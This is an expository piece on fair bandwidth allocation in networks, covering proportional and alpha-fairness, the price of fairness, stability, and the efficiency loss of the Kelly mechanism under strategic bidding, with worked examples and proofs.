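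### What would users buy with equal budgets?

In a Fisher market, a simple model named after the economist Irving Fisher, each buyer has a budget and buys the best bundle of goods it can afford. Buyers treat prices as fixed and have no other use for their money. At equilibrium, demand equals supply for every good with a positive price.

The goods in a network are the capacities of the links. A user needs the same amount on every link of the route, so a user with budget $B_r$ spends all of it and gets the rate

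$$x_r = \frac{B_r}{q_r}.$$

This is the optimality condition for weighted proportional fairness, with each user's budget as their weight. The market equilibrium also meets the other three optimality conditions, so it is the weighted proportionally fair allocation. When everyone has the same budget, the weights are equal.

Eisenberg and Gale proved a more general result in 1959. As Plaut describes it, the equilibria of a Fisher market with equal budgets are exactly the allocations that maximise Nash welfare for a large class of utilities, and the prices are the Lagrange multipliers of that maximisation problem.

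The logarithm appears because every buyer spends a fixed amount. Suppose that we maximise $\sum_r \Phi_r(u_r)$ for some increasing functions $\Phi_r$, subject to the supply of each good. At the optimum, the price of any good $j$ that buyer $r$ receives is

$$p_j = \Phi_r'(u_r)\,\frac{\partial u_r}{\partial x_{rj}}.$$

Multiplying each good's price, $\Phi_r'(u_r)\,\partial u_r/\partial x_{rj}$, by the quantity $x_{rj}$ and adding over the goods gives the buyer's total spending. If scaling all quantities by the same factor scales the buyer's utility by that factor, then $\sum_j x_{rj}\,\partial u_r/\partial x_{rj} = u_r$, and the spending is $u_r\Phi_r'(u_r)$. This must equal the budget $B_r$ whatever the buyer's utility, so $\Phi_r'(u_r) = B_r/u_r$, and $\Phi_r$ must be $B_r \log u_r$ plus a constant. If $\Phi_r$ were the square root, spending would be $\sqrt{u_r}/2$, so buyers with more utility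 would have to spend more.

The market argument does not require anyone to have logarithmic preferences. A user with logarithmic utility and real money spends the same amount at any price, but so does a user whose tokens are worthless elsewhere, because there is no benefit in saving them.

Equal budgets also guarantee that nobody prefers another user's purchases to their own, because everyone could have bought the same things. And since the total price of all the capacity equals the sum of the budgets, each of $n$ users can afford at least $1/n$ of every link. In the two-link network, the long-route user gets exactly a third of each link, while the short-route users get more of the one link they need because they don't buy capacity on the other.

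If budgets differ, the market maximises the weighted Nash welfare $\prod_r u_r^{B_r/B}$, where $B$ is the sum of the budgets. Doubling the long-route user's budget raises that user's rate from 1/3 to 1/2. The theorem takes the budgets as given, so the allocation is only as fair as they are.

The allocation can differ when users spend real money. The two users in the previous section, with utilities $4\sqrt{x}$ and $2\sqrt{x}$ in money, got 0.8 and 0.2 of the link in Kelly's scheme. If each had one token instead, they would get half each. Their aggregate utility would fall from 4.47 to 4.24, but the product of their utilities would rise from 3.2 to 4. The uneven split is better if payments reflect how much good the capacity does, but the even split is better if the first user pays more only because they have more money.

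### What the agreement between the arguments establishes

The three arguments agree only while their particular assumptions hold. Changing one assumption in each changes the long-route user's rate in the two-link network.

| Starting assumptions | Rate | Changed assumption | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planner adds utilities of $\log x$ | 0.33 | Utilities are $\sqrt{x}$ | 0.20 |
| Users bargain over rates, with a fallback of zero | 0.33 | The long-route user is guaranteed 0.2 | 0.47 |
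| Users spend equal budgets of tokens | 0.33 | The long-route user's budget is doubled | 0.50 |

The three arguments all produce the same equation, in which a user's rate times the route price equals a constant, so they do not confirm one another as independent measurements would. The constant is the coefficient of the logarithm in the first argument, the user's bargaining power in the second and the user's budget in the third. In all three, giving every user the same constant is an additional assumption.

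Proportional fairness with equal weights is therefore a reasonable standard when nobody has a prior claim to capacity and everyone should have equal purchasing power. Other standards are reasonable when these conditions fail, or when a planner has good grounds for comparing users directly. Kıbrıs notes a long-standing criticism of bargaining theory, that it treats two negotiations as identical if they have the same available utilities and fallback, even if they differ in other ways. If a hospital and a film fan share a link and both have utilities proportional to their rates, Nash's solution gives each half the capacity.

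## How does it compare with other standards for sharing?

Proportional fairness gives up some total traffic so that people with low rates get more. An operator might want to give up more than that, or less. Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, placed the options on a single scale, set by a number $\alpha \ge 0$. The $\alpha$-fair allocation maximises $\sum_r U_\alpha(x_r)$, where

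$$U_\alpha(x) = \frac{x^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} \ \text{ if } \alpha \ne 1, \qquad U_1(x) = \log x.$$

The logarithm belongs in the family because $U_\alpha$ has slope $x^{-\alpha}$, which at $\alpha = 1$ is the slope of the logarithm. The percentage test generalises in the same way. An allocation $x$ is $\alpha$-fair if $\sum_r (y_r - x_r)/x_r^{\alpha} \le 0$ for every feasible $y$.

The parameter $\alpha$ controls how much capacity the planner will take from a richer user to help a poorer one. If one user has twice the rate of another, a little extra capacity adds $2^\alpha$ times as much to the objective when it goes to the poorer user. The planner will therefore take up to $2^\alpha$ units from the richer user to give one unit to the poorer, which means one unit at $\alpha = 0$, two at $\alpha = 1$ and four at $\alpha = 2$.

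In the two-link network, each extra unit for the long-route user costs two units, one from each short-route user. The optimum is therefore where each short-route user has $2^{1/\alpha}$ times the long-route user's rate, which gives

$$x_0 = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{1/\alpha}}.$$

| $\alpha$ | Rule | Long-route user | Each short-route user | Total traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Maximum total traffic | 0 | 1 | 2 |
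| 1/2 | Sum of square roots | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 1 | Proportional fairness | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1.667 |
| 2 | Minimum potential delay | 0.414 | 0.586 | 1.586 |
| → ∞ | Max–min fairness | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

At $\alpha = 2$, the rule minimises $\sum_r 1/x_r$. Sending a file of size 1 at rate $x_r$ takes time $1/x_r$, so the rule is called minimum potential delay. Chiang calls it harmonic-mean fairness. Jacobson's TCP has an implicit utility of this form, so with equal round-trip times it produces the allocation in this row of the table.

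On a single link, every positive $\alpha$ gives equal shares. With more than one congested link, people disagree about which allocation is fair, as Mo and Walrand say of this same network. Equal rates have an obvious appeal, but they let the long-route user take up a whole unit of capacity across the two links, while each of the others takes up half a unit. The gap between the rules widens with the length of the route. In a row of ten links, the long-route user gets 0.09 under proportional fairness, with total traffic of 9.2, and 0.5 under max–min fairness, with total traffic of 5.5.

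### Max–min fairness

We can find the max–min fair allocation by raising every user's rate from zero at the same speed. When a link fills up, we fix the rates of the users who cross it, and we keep raising the others until every user crosses a full link.

In the two-link network with capacities of 1 and 2, max–min fairness raises all three rates together to 0.5, when the first link is full. The long-route user and the first short-route user stop there, and the second short-route user goes on to 1.5. Proportional fairness gives them 0.423, 0.577 and 1.577 respectively. Compared with max–min fairness, it lowers the long-route user's rate by 15.5% and raises the first short-route user's by 15.5%. Those changes cancel, so the total proportional change is positive only because of the 5.2% gain to the second short-route user, who already has three times as much as anyone else. Someone who thinks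 that this gain should count for nothing has a reason to prefer max–min fairness.

Max–min fairness is the limit of the family because a large $\alpha$ magnifies small differences in rate. If two users have rates of 0.5 and 0.6, extra capacity for the slower user counts $1.2^\alpha$ times as much as for the faster one, which is about 6 times at $\alpha = 10$ and more than 80 million times at $\alpha = 100$. Mo and Walrand use this in their proof. If the limit were not max–min fair, some user's rate could be raised by lowering only higher rates, and for a large enough $\alpha$ that gain would outweigh the combined losses.

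### How much total utility does fairness cost?

Researchers in air traffic control had devised flight schedules that would greatly reduce the total cost of delays, but most went unused, apparently because some airlines would have lost out. Starting from this example, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011) asked in *The Price of Fairness* how much a fair allocation reduces total utility in general. They defined the price of fairness as that loss as a fraction of the highest possible total utility.

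Their main theorem has two assumptions. The set of utility combinations that the users can achieve must be convex, closed and bounded, and the highest utility that each user could get must be the same for everyone. With $n$ users, the price is then at most

$$1 - \frac{2\sqrt{n}-1}{n} \ \text{ for proportional fairness}, \qquad 1 - \frac{4n}{(n+1)^2} \ \text{ for max–min fairness}.$$

| Users | Proportional fairness | Max–min fairness |
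|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 17.9% | 25% |
| 5 | 30.6% | 44.4% |
| 100 | 81% | 96.1% |

The two-link network with utility equal to rate meets both assumptions. Its highest total utility is 2. Max–min fairness reduces this by 25%, the largest reduction possible with three users. Proportional fairness reduces it by 16.7%, a little under the bound. The bound is exact when $\sqrt{n}$ is a whole number, and *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) gives the exact largest reduction for every other $n$. This is 6.7% for two users and one sixth for three, so the two-link network is also a worst case for proportional fairness.

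The bound for proportional fairness follows from the percentage test. Scale utilities so that each user's maximum is 1. Let $v_r$ be user $r$'s utility under proportional fairness, $u_r$ the same user's utility in the allocation with the highest total, and $S$ that total. The test says that $\sum_r u_r/v_r \le n$. Applied to an allocation that gives user $r$ the maximum of 1, it also says that $v_r \ge 1/n$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

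$$S^2 \le \Big(\sum_r \frac{u_r}{v_r}\Big)\Big(\sum_r u_r v_r\Big) \le n \sum_r u_r v_r,$$

and since $v_r \ge 1/n$, we also have $\sum_r (1-u_r)v_r \ge (n-S)/n$. Adding the two lower bounds gives $\sum_r v_r \ge (S^2 + n - S)/n$. The fair total is therefore at least a fraction $S/n + 1/S - 1/n$ of the highest total, and this fraction is smallest at $S = \sqrt{n}$, where it equals $(2\sqrt{n}-1)/n$.

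The 81% loss for a hundred users occurs, for example, in a row of ten links, each with a capacity of 1. Each link has one short-route user who uses only that link, and the other 90 users send traffic along the whole row. The highest possible total is 10, which gives each short-route user a full link and the other 90 users nothing. Proportional fairness gives 0.1 to each short-route user and 0.01 to each long-route user, for a total of 1.9. This loses most of the traffic, but all 100 users get a share instead of only ten.

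The loss in total utility from fair sharing also depends heavily on the utilities. If everyone in the two-link network has the utility $\sqrt{x}$, total utility is 1.2% below the maximum under proportional fairness and 5.1% below it under max–min fairness.

Proportional fairness can lose much more total utility if the users' maximum utilities differ. Suppose a whole link is worth 100 to one person and 1 to another, and a share of it is worth proportionally less. Proportional fairness gives each person half, for a total of 50.5, whereas giving the first person the whole link would yield 100. *Tight Bounds* shows that two people with these maximum utilities can never lose more than this 49.5%. But the loss is meaningful only if we can compare the two people's utilities.

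### When users come and go

All these comparisons assume a fixed set of users. In practice, users arrive with a file to send and leave when they have sent it, so a sharing rule also affects how many are on the network at once.

Lin, Shroff and Srikant (2008), in *On the Connection-Level Stability of Congestion-Controlled Communication Networks*, describe the standard model, in which users of route $s$ arrive at random at an average rate $\lambda_s$ and file sizes are exponentially distributed. The load $\rho_s$ is the average amount of data arriving for the route per second. The network is stable if the number of users present does not grow without limit. No sharing rule can keep it stable if the total load on any link exceeds its capacity.

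Thomas Bonald and Laurent Massoulié proved in 2001 that $\alpha$-fair sharing keeps a network stable for every $\alpha > 0$ whenever the total load on each link is below its capacity.

Maximising total traffic, the case $\alpha = 0$, can fail this test. Suppose that each link of the two-link network has a short-route load of 0.5 and that the long-route load is 0.3, so each link's total load is 0.8, below its capacity of 1. When both links have short-route users, maximising total traffic gives the long route nothing. When only one link has them, every way of filling that link gives the same total, and we can suppose that the operator favours the short route there too. Long-route files then move only when neither link has a short-route user. Each link is free of short-route users half the time, independently of the other, so both are free a quarter of the time. The long route can therefore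 carry only 0.25 units per second, less than its load of 0.3, and its backlog grows without limit.

The rule that carries the most traffic at each moment carries less in the long run, an average of 1.25 units per second against 1.3 under any rule with a positive $\alpha$.

With a positive $\alpha$, a backlog corrects itself, because a route's share grows with the number of people on it. For proportional fairness we can show this with the percentage test, if we ignore randomness and follow only the averages. Let $n_s$ be the number of users on route $s$ and $X_s$ their combined rate. Then $n_s$ changes at the rate $\lambda_s(1 - X_s/\rho_s)$. Measure the backlog by $V = \sum_s n_s^2/(2\lambda_s)$, so that

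$$\frac{dV}{dt} = -\sum_s n_s \frac{X_s - \rho_s}{\rho_s}.$$

The sum is the weighted total of percentage changes from the loads to the proportionally fair rates. Since $u - 1 \ge \log u$, it is at least $\sum_s n_s \log(X_s/\rho_s)$. If the loads would still fit after growing by a fraction $\varepsilon$, the proportionally fair rates give $\sum_s n_s \log X_s$ at least as large a value as those larger loads would, because they maximise it. So $V$ falls at a speed of at least $\log(1+\varepsilon)$ times the number of users present.

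However, a network with a small $\alpha$ can be stable and still have very long waits. With one short-route user on each link, the long route's users together get half the capacity only once there are $2^{1/\alpha}$ of them, which is 2 users at $\alpha = 1$ but 1,024 at $\alpha = 0.1$.

The theorem also assumes that rates jump to the new optimum whenever a user arrives or leaves. Lin and colleagues doubted this, partly because the step size that guarantees convergence for a fixed set of users shrinks as the number of users grows. They proved that a large class of price-based algorithms can handle the same loads even if the rates never settle. The theorem assumes exponentially distributed file sizes, but real file sizes vary much more. It also requires a fixed, convex feasible region. Interference or changing signal strength can break that condition in wireless networks, and the loads that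 a network can sustain may then depend on $\alpha$.

### Are flows the right thing to compare?

The model is about users, but the Internet's congestion control works on flows, the separate connections that applications open. Bob Briscoe, a network researcher at BT, thought this made the debate between max–min and proportional fairness irrelevant. In *Flow Rate Fairness* (2007), he argued that fairness matters between people and organisations, and that nobody had given a reason for treating information transfers equally.

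Treating flows equally also lets users get a larger share by opening extra connections. Routers cannot reliably tell which flows belong together, and users can cooperate to hide this. In Briscoe's example, three pairs of computers relay parts of one another's traffic, so their three transfers look like nine flows. A fourth pair with a single flow then gets a tenth of the link, while each of the others gets three tenths.

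The rule also doesn't account for how long each person uses the link. If the link is shared equally at every instant, a person who downloads all day and a person who connects for a minute have the same rate during that minute, and under the rule they are treated equally.

Briscoe instead proposes comparing the burden that people place on others, measured by *congestion volume*, the amount of a user's data that meets congestion. If two users send 200 and 300 kilobits per second into a line that carries 450, the line must drop a tenth of what it receives. Over half a second, their congestion volumes are 10 and 15 kilobits. Congestion volume can be added up across all of a person's flows and over any length of time.

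Briscoe's proposal is very close to Kelly's scheme, and he presents it as a revival of Kelly's work. If weights come from payments, opening extra connections gains nothing, because the payment is split among them, and a person who sends for ten hours pays for ten hours. Briscoe objects to proportional fairness when users can choose their weights for free or when every flow has an equal weight. He regards weighted proportional fairness as a possible result of charging for congestion, not as the definition of fairness.

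Kelly's scheme makes bills unpredictable, which customers dislike. Briscoe proposed that customers keep paying a flat fee, which would buy a monthly allowance of congestion volume. The provider would enforce this allowance where the customer connects.

Brown, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2020), in *On the Future of Congestion Control for the Public Internet*, accept Briscoe's criticism and extend it to Kelly's approach. They argue that maximising the sum of flows' utilities ignores who has paid for service, since people and companies pay for access to a network, not for individual flows. They propose that each access contract include a share that applies during congestion. A customer with a share of 4 who sends three quarters of their traffic through one exit from the provider's network has a share of 3 at that exit. The next network then applies the share it has agreed with the provider.

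Their objection seems to me to be more about billing than about the optimisation, since Kelly's mathematics allows a weight to belong to an access contract. The two approaches differ when traffic crosses several congested links. Under Brown and colleagues' proposal, each exit divides its capacity by shares, regardless of the congestion traffic meets elsewhere, so the result is closer to weighted max–min fairness.

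Rates may be the wrong measure even if we compare the right people. Zapletal and Kuipers, in *Slowdown as a Metric for Congestion Control Fairness*, point out that Internet users typically care about how long a transfer takes. Suppose two people send files of 1 and 10 units over a link that carries one unit per second. With equal rates, the files finish after 2 and 11 seconds. If the short file goes first, they finish after 1 and 11 seconds, so one person gains and the other loses nothing. Every $\alpha$-fair rule with $\alpha > 0$ gives equal rates here, and so the slower outcome.

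### Traffic that needs a minimum rate

The theory also assumes concave utilities, which do not suit a telephone call or a live video stream. Suppose two calls share a link of capacity 1, and each has a utility of 1 at a rate of 0.6 or more and 0 below that. Proportional fairness in rates gives each call 0.5, so both fail. Carrying only one call would give a total utility of 1.

Prices do not help either. At any price below 1/0.6 per unit, both callers want 0.6 and the link is overloaded, and at any higher price neither wants any capacity. Bertsimas and colleagues use a similar example to show why their theorem needs convexity. If two people can either give everything to one of them, who gets a utility of 1, or split it and get a tiny utility $\varepsilon$ each, the split is the fair choice under both fairness rules, and the price of fairness is $1 - 2\varepsilon$.

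The usual answer is admission control, which Shenker had recommended for such traffic. The network accepts a call only if it can carry it properly, reserves the 0.6, and shares the remaining 0.4 among elastic users. Admission control doesn't settle which caller gets in. A coin toss would give each caller an expected utility of one half. The set of feasible expected utilities is convex again, so the product rule picks this lottery, though the caller who loses the toss still gets no service.

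### Who chooses α?

The six conditions that Plaut lists for a reasonable measure of welfare lead to this family but leave $\alpha$ open. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, admit that the notion of the right objective "can be fairly nebulous". A planner can make the choice more concrete by asking how many units we may take from someone with twice the rate to give one unit to the poorer person. An answer of two corresponds to $\alpha = 1$. Answers will vary between people and between uses, such as hospitals and video games.

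A more practical argument for $\alpha = 1$ comes from prices. Plaut describes a result that extends the market with equal budgets to every $\alpha > 0$. To support the $\alpha$-fair allocation, a link has to charge $q\,x^{\alpha}$ for a rate of $x$, where $q$ is a constant for that link. At $\alpha = 2$, a user who doubles their rate pays four times as much, but could halve that charge by splitting the traffic equally between two connections. For $\alpha$ below 1, splitting costs more, so people gain by pooling their traffic into one connection. The charge stays the same however people divide their traffic only at $\alpha = 1$. Briscoe found that fairness between flows lacks this property.

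## How much is lost when users anticipate their effect on the price?

A large user can gain by bidding less, even when charges are proportional to rates. Kelly's theorem assumes that users take the price as given, so it does not guarantee the social optimum in this case.

### The game on one link

In the Kelly mechanism on a link of capacity $C$, user $r$ bids $w_r$ and receives the rate $d_r = C w_r/W$, where $W$ is the sum of all bids. The price per unit is $\mu = W/C$, and each user wants to maximise $U_r(d_r) - w_r$.

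A price taker expects one more unit of money to buy $1/\mu$ more capacity. In fact a higher bid also raises the price. Differentiating $d_r$ with the other bids fixed gives

$$\frac{\partial d_r}{\partial w_r} = \frac{C}{W}\Big(1 - \frac{w_r}{W}\Big) = \frac{1}{\mu}\Big(1 - \frac{d_r}{C}\Big).$$

Suppose the bids on a link of capacity 1 add up to 1. A user with half the link who bids 0.1 more would get another 0.1 at the old price, but the higher bid raises the price, so the user gets only another 0.045. A user with a hundredth of the link who bids 0.001 more gets another 0.00099, almost the 0.001 a price taker would expect.

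Users who buy any capacity stop bidding when the last unit of money adds exactly one unit of utility. The two kinds of user therefore stop at different points:

$$U_r'(d_r) = \mu \ \text{ (price taker)}, \qquad U_r'(d_r)\Big(1 - \frac{d_r}{C}\Big) = \mu \ \text{ (price-anticipating user)}.$$

A user who buys nothing has $U_r'(0) \le \mu$ whether or not users anticipate their effect on the price, because a tiny bid hardly moves it. The factor $1 - d_r/C$ is smallest for the largest users, so they hold back most.

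In the earlier example, two users with utilities $4\sqrt{x}$ and $2\sqrt{x}$ share a link of capacity 1. If both anticipate their effect on the price, the first user's rate $x$ satisfies $2(1-x)/\sqrt{x} = x/\sqrt{1-x}$, so $x \approx 0.61$.

| | Price takers | Price-anticipating users |
|---|---|---|
| First user's rate | 0.8 | 0.61 |
| Second user's rate | 0.2 | 0.39 |
| Price | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| First user's utility minus payment | 1.79 | 2.53 |
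| Second user's utility minus payment | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| Aggregate utility | 4.47 | 4.38 |

Aggregate utility falls by only 2%, although the link's owner collects less than half as much.

### Why there is exactly one equilibrium

If only one person bids, the game has no equilibrium. Any positive bid wins the whole link, so a smaller positive bid is always better, but a bid of zero wins nothing.

With two or more users there is always exactly one equilibrium, as Bruce Hajek and G. Gopalakrishnan proved in 2002. Their proof, which Johari and Tsitsiklis adapt, treats the game as if it had price takers with different utilities. For each user, define the modified utility

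$$\hat U_r(d) = \Big(1 - \frac{d}{C}\Big)U_r(d) + \frac{1}{C}\int_0^d U_r(z)\,dz.$$

The slope of $\hat U_r$ is $(1 - d/C)\,U_r'(d)$, because the two terms in $U_r(d)/C$ cancel. A price-anticipating user with utility $U_r$ therefore chooses the same allocation as a price taker with utility $\hat U_r$. Price takers reach the allocation that maximises the sum of their utilities, so the equilibrium of the game maximises $\sum_r \hat U_r(d_r)$.

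This maximum is unique because $\hat U_r$ is strictly concave: its slope keeps falling as $d$ grows, even if $U_r$ is a straight line. No user holds the whole link at the maximum, because that user's modified slope would be zero and moving a little capacity to anyone else would increase the sum.

For the earlier pair of bidders with utilities $2x$ and $x$, the modified utilities are $2(x - x^2/2)$ and $x - x^2/2$. If the first bidder gets a share $x$ of the link and the second gets $1-x$, the slopes are equal when $2(1-x) = x$, which confirms that the first bidder gets two thirds of the link.

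### From one half to three quarters

The modified utilities also give a quick bound on the loss. $\hat U_r(d)$ is an average of values of $U_r$, with weight $1 - d/C$ on the value at $d$ and weight $d/C$ spread evenly over the rates from 0 to $d$. None of these values exceeds $U_r(d)$, so $\hat U_r \le U_r$. If $U_r$ is concave and $U_r(0) \ge 0$, its average over the rates from 0 to $d$ is at least half of $U_r(d)$, so $\hat U_r \ge U_r/2$. Writing $d^G$ for the equilibrium and $d^S$ for the social optimum,

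$$\tfrac12\sum_r U_r(d^S_r) \le \sum_r \hat U_r(d^S_r) \le \sum_r \hat U_r(d^G_r) \le \sum_r U_r(d^G_r).$$

The middle inequality holds because the equilibrium maximises the sum of the modified utilities. Selfish bidding therefore loses at most half of the maximum aggregate utility.

Johari and Tsitsiklis raised the guarantee from 1/2 to 3/4 and showed that no higher guarantee is possible. Their proof first reduces the problem to straight-line utilities by taking any equilibrium and replacing each user's utility curve with its tangent at that user's equilibrium rate. The equilibrium conditions depend only on the slopes at those rates, so the same rates are still an equilibrium, with the same aggregate utility. Since a concave curve never rises above its tangent, the maximum aggregate utility stays the same or rises.

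Each tangent has the form $\alpha_r x + k_r$. The constant $k_r$ cannot be negative, because the tangent is never below the curve and $U_r(0) \ge 0$. Dropping the constants subtracts the same amount from the equilibrium total and the best total, which can only lower the ratio between them. (If the totals are 5 and 6, subtracting 1 from each lowers the ratio from 0.83 to 0.8.) The worst ratios therefore occur when every utility is $\alpha_r x$.

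Now choose units so that $C = 1$ and the steepest slope is 1, and call the user with that slope user 1. The social optimum gives user 1 the whole link, for a total of 1. Let $d$ be user 1's rate at equilibrium. The price is then $1 - d$, so every other bidder has $\alpha_r(1 - d_r) = 1 - d$, and aggregate utility is

$$d + (1-d)\sum_{r \ge 2}\frac{d_r}{1-d_r}.$$

The other users share $1-d$ between them. Because $z/(1-z)$ is convex, the sum is smallest when they all have equal rates, and it falls further as their number grows. In the limit each $d_r$ is negligible, the sum is $1-d$, and the total is

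$$d + (1-d)^2 = 1 - d(1-d).$$

This is smallest at $d = 1/2$, where it equals 3/4.

The formula also limits the loss in each case. At equilibrium the user with the steepest slope has the largest rate, so the loss is at most $d(1-d)$, where $d$ is the largest user's share of the link. If nobody has more than 1% of the link, the loss is below 1%. If one user has 90%, the loss is at most 9%, because little capacity is left to misallocate.

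Minimising the exact total for a fixed number of users gives the worst loss for that number.

| Users | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| 2 | 17.2% |
| 3 | 20.2% |
| 10 | 23.7% |
| 100 | 24.9% |
| No limit | 25% |

### The worst case

Caragiannis and Voudouris (2018), in *Welfare guarantees for proportional allocations*, give the bids for a family of games that approaches the worst case. In one of these games, a large user has utility $x$ and each of 100 small users has utility $\tfrac{100}{199}x$, whose slope is just above 1/2. The large user bids 1/4 and each small user bids 1/400. The bids add up to 1/2, so the price is 1/2 and the large user gets half the link.

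An extra unit of capacity is worth 1 to the large user, twice the price. But with half the link already in hand, a higher bid buys only half as much as it would at a fixed price, so bidding more brings no gain. The small users value capacity at almost exactly the price. Aggregate utility is

$$\frac12 + \frac12\cdot\frac{100}{199} \approx 0.751,$$

against 1 if the large user had the whole link. As price takers, all the users would end with nothing after their payments. By holding back, the large user ends with 1/4.

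### The assumption that utility at zero is not negative

The proof requires $U_r(0) \ge 0$, and the theorem is false without this condition. In the example with 100 small users, if we subtract 0.7 from the large user's utility at every rate, no slope changes, so everyone bids as before. The best total is now 0.3 and the equilibrium total is 0.051, which is 17% of the best. If we subtract 0.8 instead, the equilibrium total is negative.

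The percentage loss depends on where we set the zero of utility. Applying the theorem to $U_r(x) - U_r(0)$ removes this dependence and shows that the loss is at most a quarter of what users gain when the link goes from idle to optimally shared. This requires $U_r(0)$ to be finite, so it does not cover logarithmic utilities.

### The same bound in road traffic

Two years before Johari and Tsitsiklis published their theorem, Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos found a matching bound for a traffic game in which drivers choose the fastest road and ignore the delay they cause to others. If the delay on each road is a constant plus a multiple of its traffic, total travel time at equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the minimum. Johari and Tsitsiklis could not say whether the match was more than a coincidence, partly because the loss in the traffic game has no limit for general delay functions, while the loss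 in their own game is at most a quarter for every concave utility.

Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2013), in *The Price of Anarchy of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism Revisited*, explained the match with a shorter proof. Let $e$ be the equilibrium on a link of capacity 1 and $x$ the social optimum. The equilibrium conditions are also the conditions for $e$ to maximise $\sum_r (1-e_r)U_r(y_r)$ over all feasible $y$, with the weights $1-e_r$ held fixed. Comparing $e$ with $x$ in this sum and rearranging gives

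$$\sum_r U_r(x_r) - \sum_r U_r(e_r) \le \sum_r e_r\big(U_r(x_r) - U_r(e_r)\big).$$

We can ignore users with $x_r \le e_r$, whose terms are zero or negative. For the others, each term on the right is the area of a small rectangle with width $e_r$ and height $U_r(x_r) - U_r(e_r)$, which fits inside a large rectangle with width $x_r$ and height $U_r(x_r)$. If $U_r$ is concave and $U_r(0) \ge 0$, then $U_r(e_r) \ge t\,U_r(x_r)$, where $t = e_r/x_r$. The small rectangle therefore fills at most a fraction $t(1-t)$ of the large one, and this fraction is at most a quarter. Since $x_r \le 1$, the large rectangle's area is at most $U_r(x_r)$. Summing over users, the loss is at most a quarter of the optimum.

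The loss in the traffic game depends on the same fraction, with traffic in place of the rate and delay in place of utility. When delay rises very steeply near a road's capacity, its curve is convex and the small rectangle can fill nearly all of the large one.

Correa and colleagues also extended the analysis to some non-concave utilities. An equilibrium still exists and is unique if $U''/U' \le 1/(1-x)$, which allows some increasing returns. If $U'' \le U'$ at every rate, as for $e^x - 1$, users get at least 42% of the maximum aggregate utility, though the true figure may be higher.

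### Networks

In Kelly's scheme for networks, each user makes one payment for the whole route. Johari and Tsitsiklis instead let users bid separately on each link. Each link divides its capacity among users in proportion to their bids, and users then send as much as their allocated capacity allows. A user with a single route can send at the smallest rate allocated along it.

Suppose all three users of the two-link network have a utility equal to their rate. At equilibrium the long-route user bids 1/9 on each link and each short-route user bids 2/9. The price of each link is 1/3, and the rates are 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3. Aggregate utility is 5/3, one sixth below the maximum of 2. These rates happen to be proportionally fair, because each user pays 2/9 in total and equal payments mean equal weights.

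If the links have different capacities, there may be no equilibrium. Suppose every user's route crosses two links, with capacities 1 and 2. If anyone bids on the larger link, all of its capacity is allocated, so at least one user gets more there than on the smaller link and can lower their bid on the larger link without losing any rate. Bids on that link therefore keep falling, but they can't settle at zero, because nobody would then get any capacity there and one user could win the whole link with a tiny bid.

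Johari and Tsitsiklis fixed this by letting users also request a rate on each link. The requests for a link count only if nobody has bid for it, and users then receive the rates they requested if the total fits within its capacity. In the example, users compete for the smaller link as if it were the only one, and request the same rates on the larger link at no charge. The larger link has spare capacity, so the optimality conditions for a network also require its price to be zero.

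With this change an equilibrium always exists. Johari and Tsitsiklis proved this by adding an imaginary user who bids a small amount on every link, which removes the jump at zero, and then letting that amount shrink to zero. Every equilibrium of the original game is also an equilibrium of the new one. They did not settle whether the equilibrium is unique in general.

The guarantee of 3/4 holds for every equilibrium of the extended game. To prove it, Johari and Tsitsiklis treated each link as a separate game. They gave each user a fixed value per unit of capacity on each link, chosen so that the user's actual bids are also the best bids in these separate games. The equilibrium on each link then loses at most a quarter of the best total utility for that link, and because the original utilities are concave, adding up these bounds gives the guarantee for the whole network.

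In the two-link example, the long-route user values each unit at 1, which splits into 1/2 on each link. Each link then has one bidder who values a unit at 1 and another who values it at 1/2. Both links and the whole network reach 5/6 of their best totals.

The argument does not depend on what users do with the capacity. Users may have several routes, and the resources could be raw materials instead of links, with firms bidding for them and earning profits that are concave in the amounts they get. Longer routes and larger networks do not make the worst case worse, because the loss on a single link can already reach the 25% limit.

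### Other settings and other measures of welfare

The guarantee changes with the setting, and in some settings aggregate utility is not the right thing to measure.

| Setting | What we compare | Guaranteed share of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed capacity, one link or a network | Aggregate utility | 3/4 (exact) |
| Capacity supplied at a rising cost | Aggregate utility minus cost | 0.66 (exact) |
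| Users unsure of one another's utilities, one link | Expected aggregate utility | At least 1/2 |
| The same, with routes that need all of $m$ links | Expected aggregate utility | No more than $2/\sqrt{m}$ |
| Budget limits, one link | Liquid welfare, which caps each user's utility at their budget | 1/2 (exact) |

### Capacity at a rising cost

Johari, Tsitsiklis and Shie Mannor studied links without a fixed capacity. A link can carry any total rate $f$, at a cost that rises ever faster with $f$. It charges its marginal cost $p(f)$ per unit and sets $f$ so that the bids add up to $f\,p(f)$. Their measure of welfare is the *aggregate surplus*, which is aggregate utility minus the link's cost.

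Higher bids now bring in more capacity as well as raising the price, so users hold back less. If the price rises smoothly, a user with rate $d$ stops bidding when

$$U'(d)\Big(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{d}{f}\Big) = p(f),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which the price rises when traffic grows by 1%. For $p(f) = f$, $\varepsilon$ is 1, and the correction is half as large as on a link with fixed capacity. Even a lone user now has a best bid. With utility $x$ and price $p(f) = f$, that user buys half a unit instead of the optimal whole unit, and the surplus is 3/8 instead of 1/2.

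The surplus at equilibrium is at least $4\sqrt2 - 5 \approx 0.657$ of the maximum, so the loss is at most about 34%. As before, the worst case has one large user with slope 1 and many small ones. In this case, the price rises linearly from zero to 0.586 at a total rate of 1, and then almost vertically.

In that case the large user gets 0.414 units and everyone else values capacity at 0.586 per unit. Aggregate utility is 0.757, against a best value of 1, a loss of 24%. Carrying the traffic costs 0.293 under both allocations. Subtracting this cost leaves 0.464, against a best value of 0.707, so the same absolute loss is now 34% of the best value.

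If the price is a power of $f$, then as the exponent grows, capacity becomes almost free up to a hard limit and the largest possible loss returns to 25%. The 34% bound also holds in networks.

### When users do not know one another's utilities

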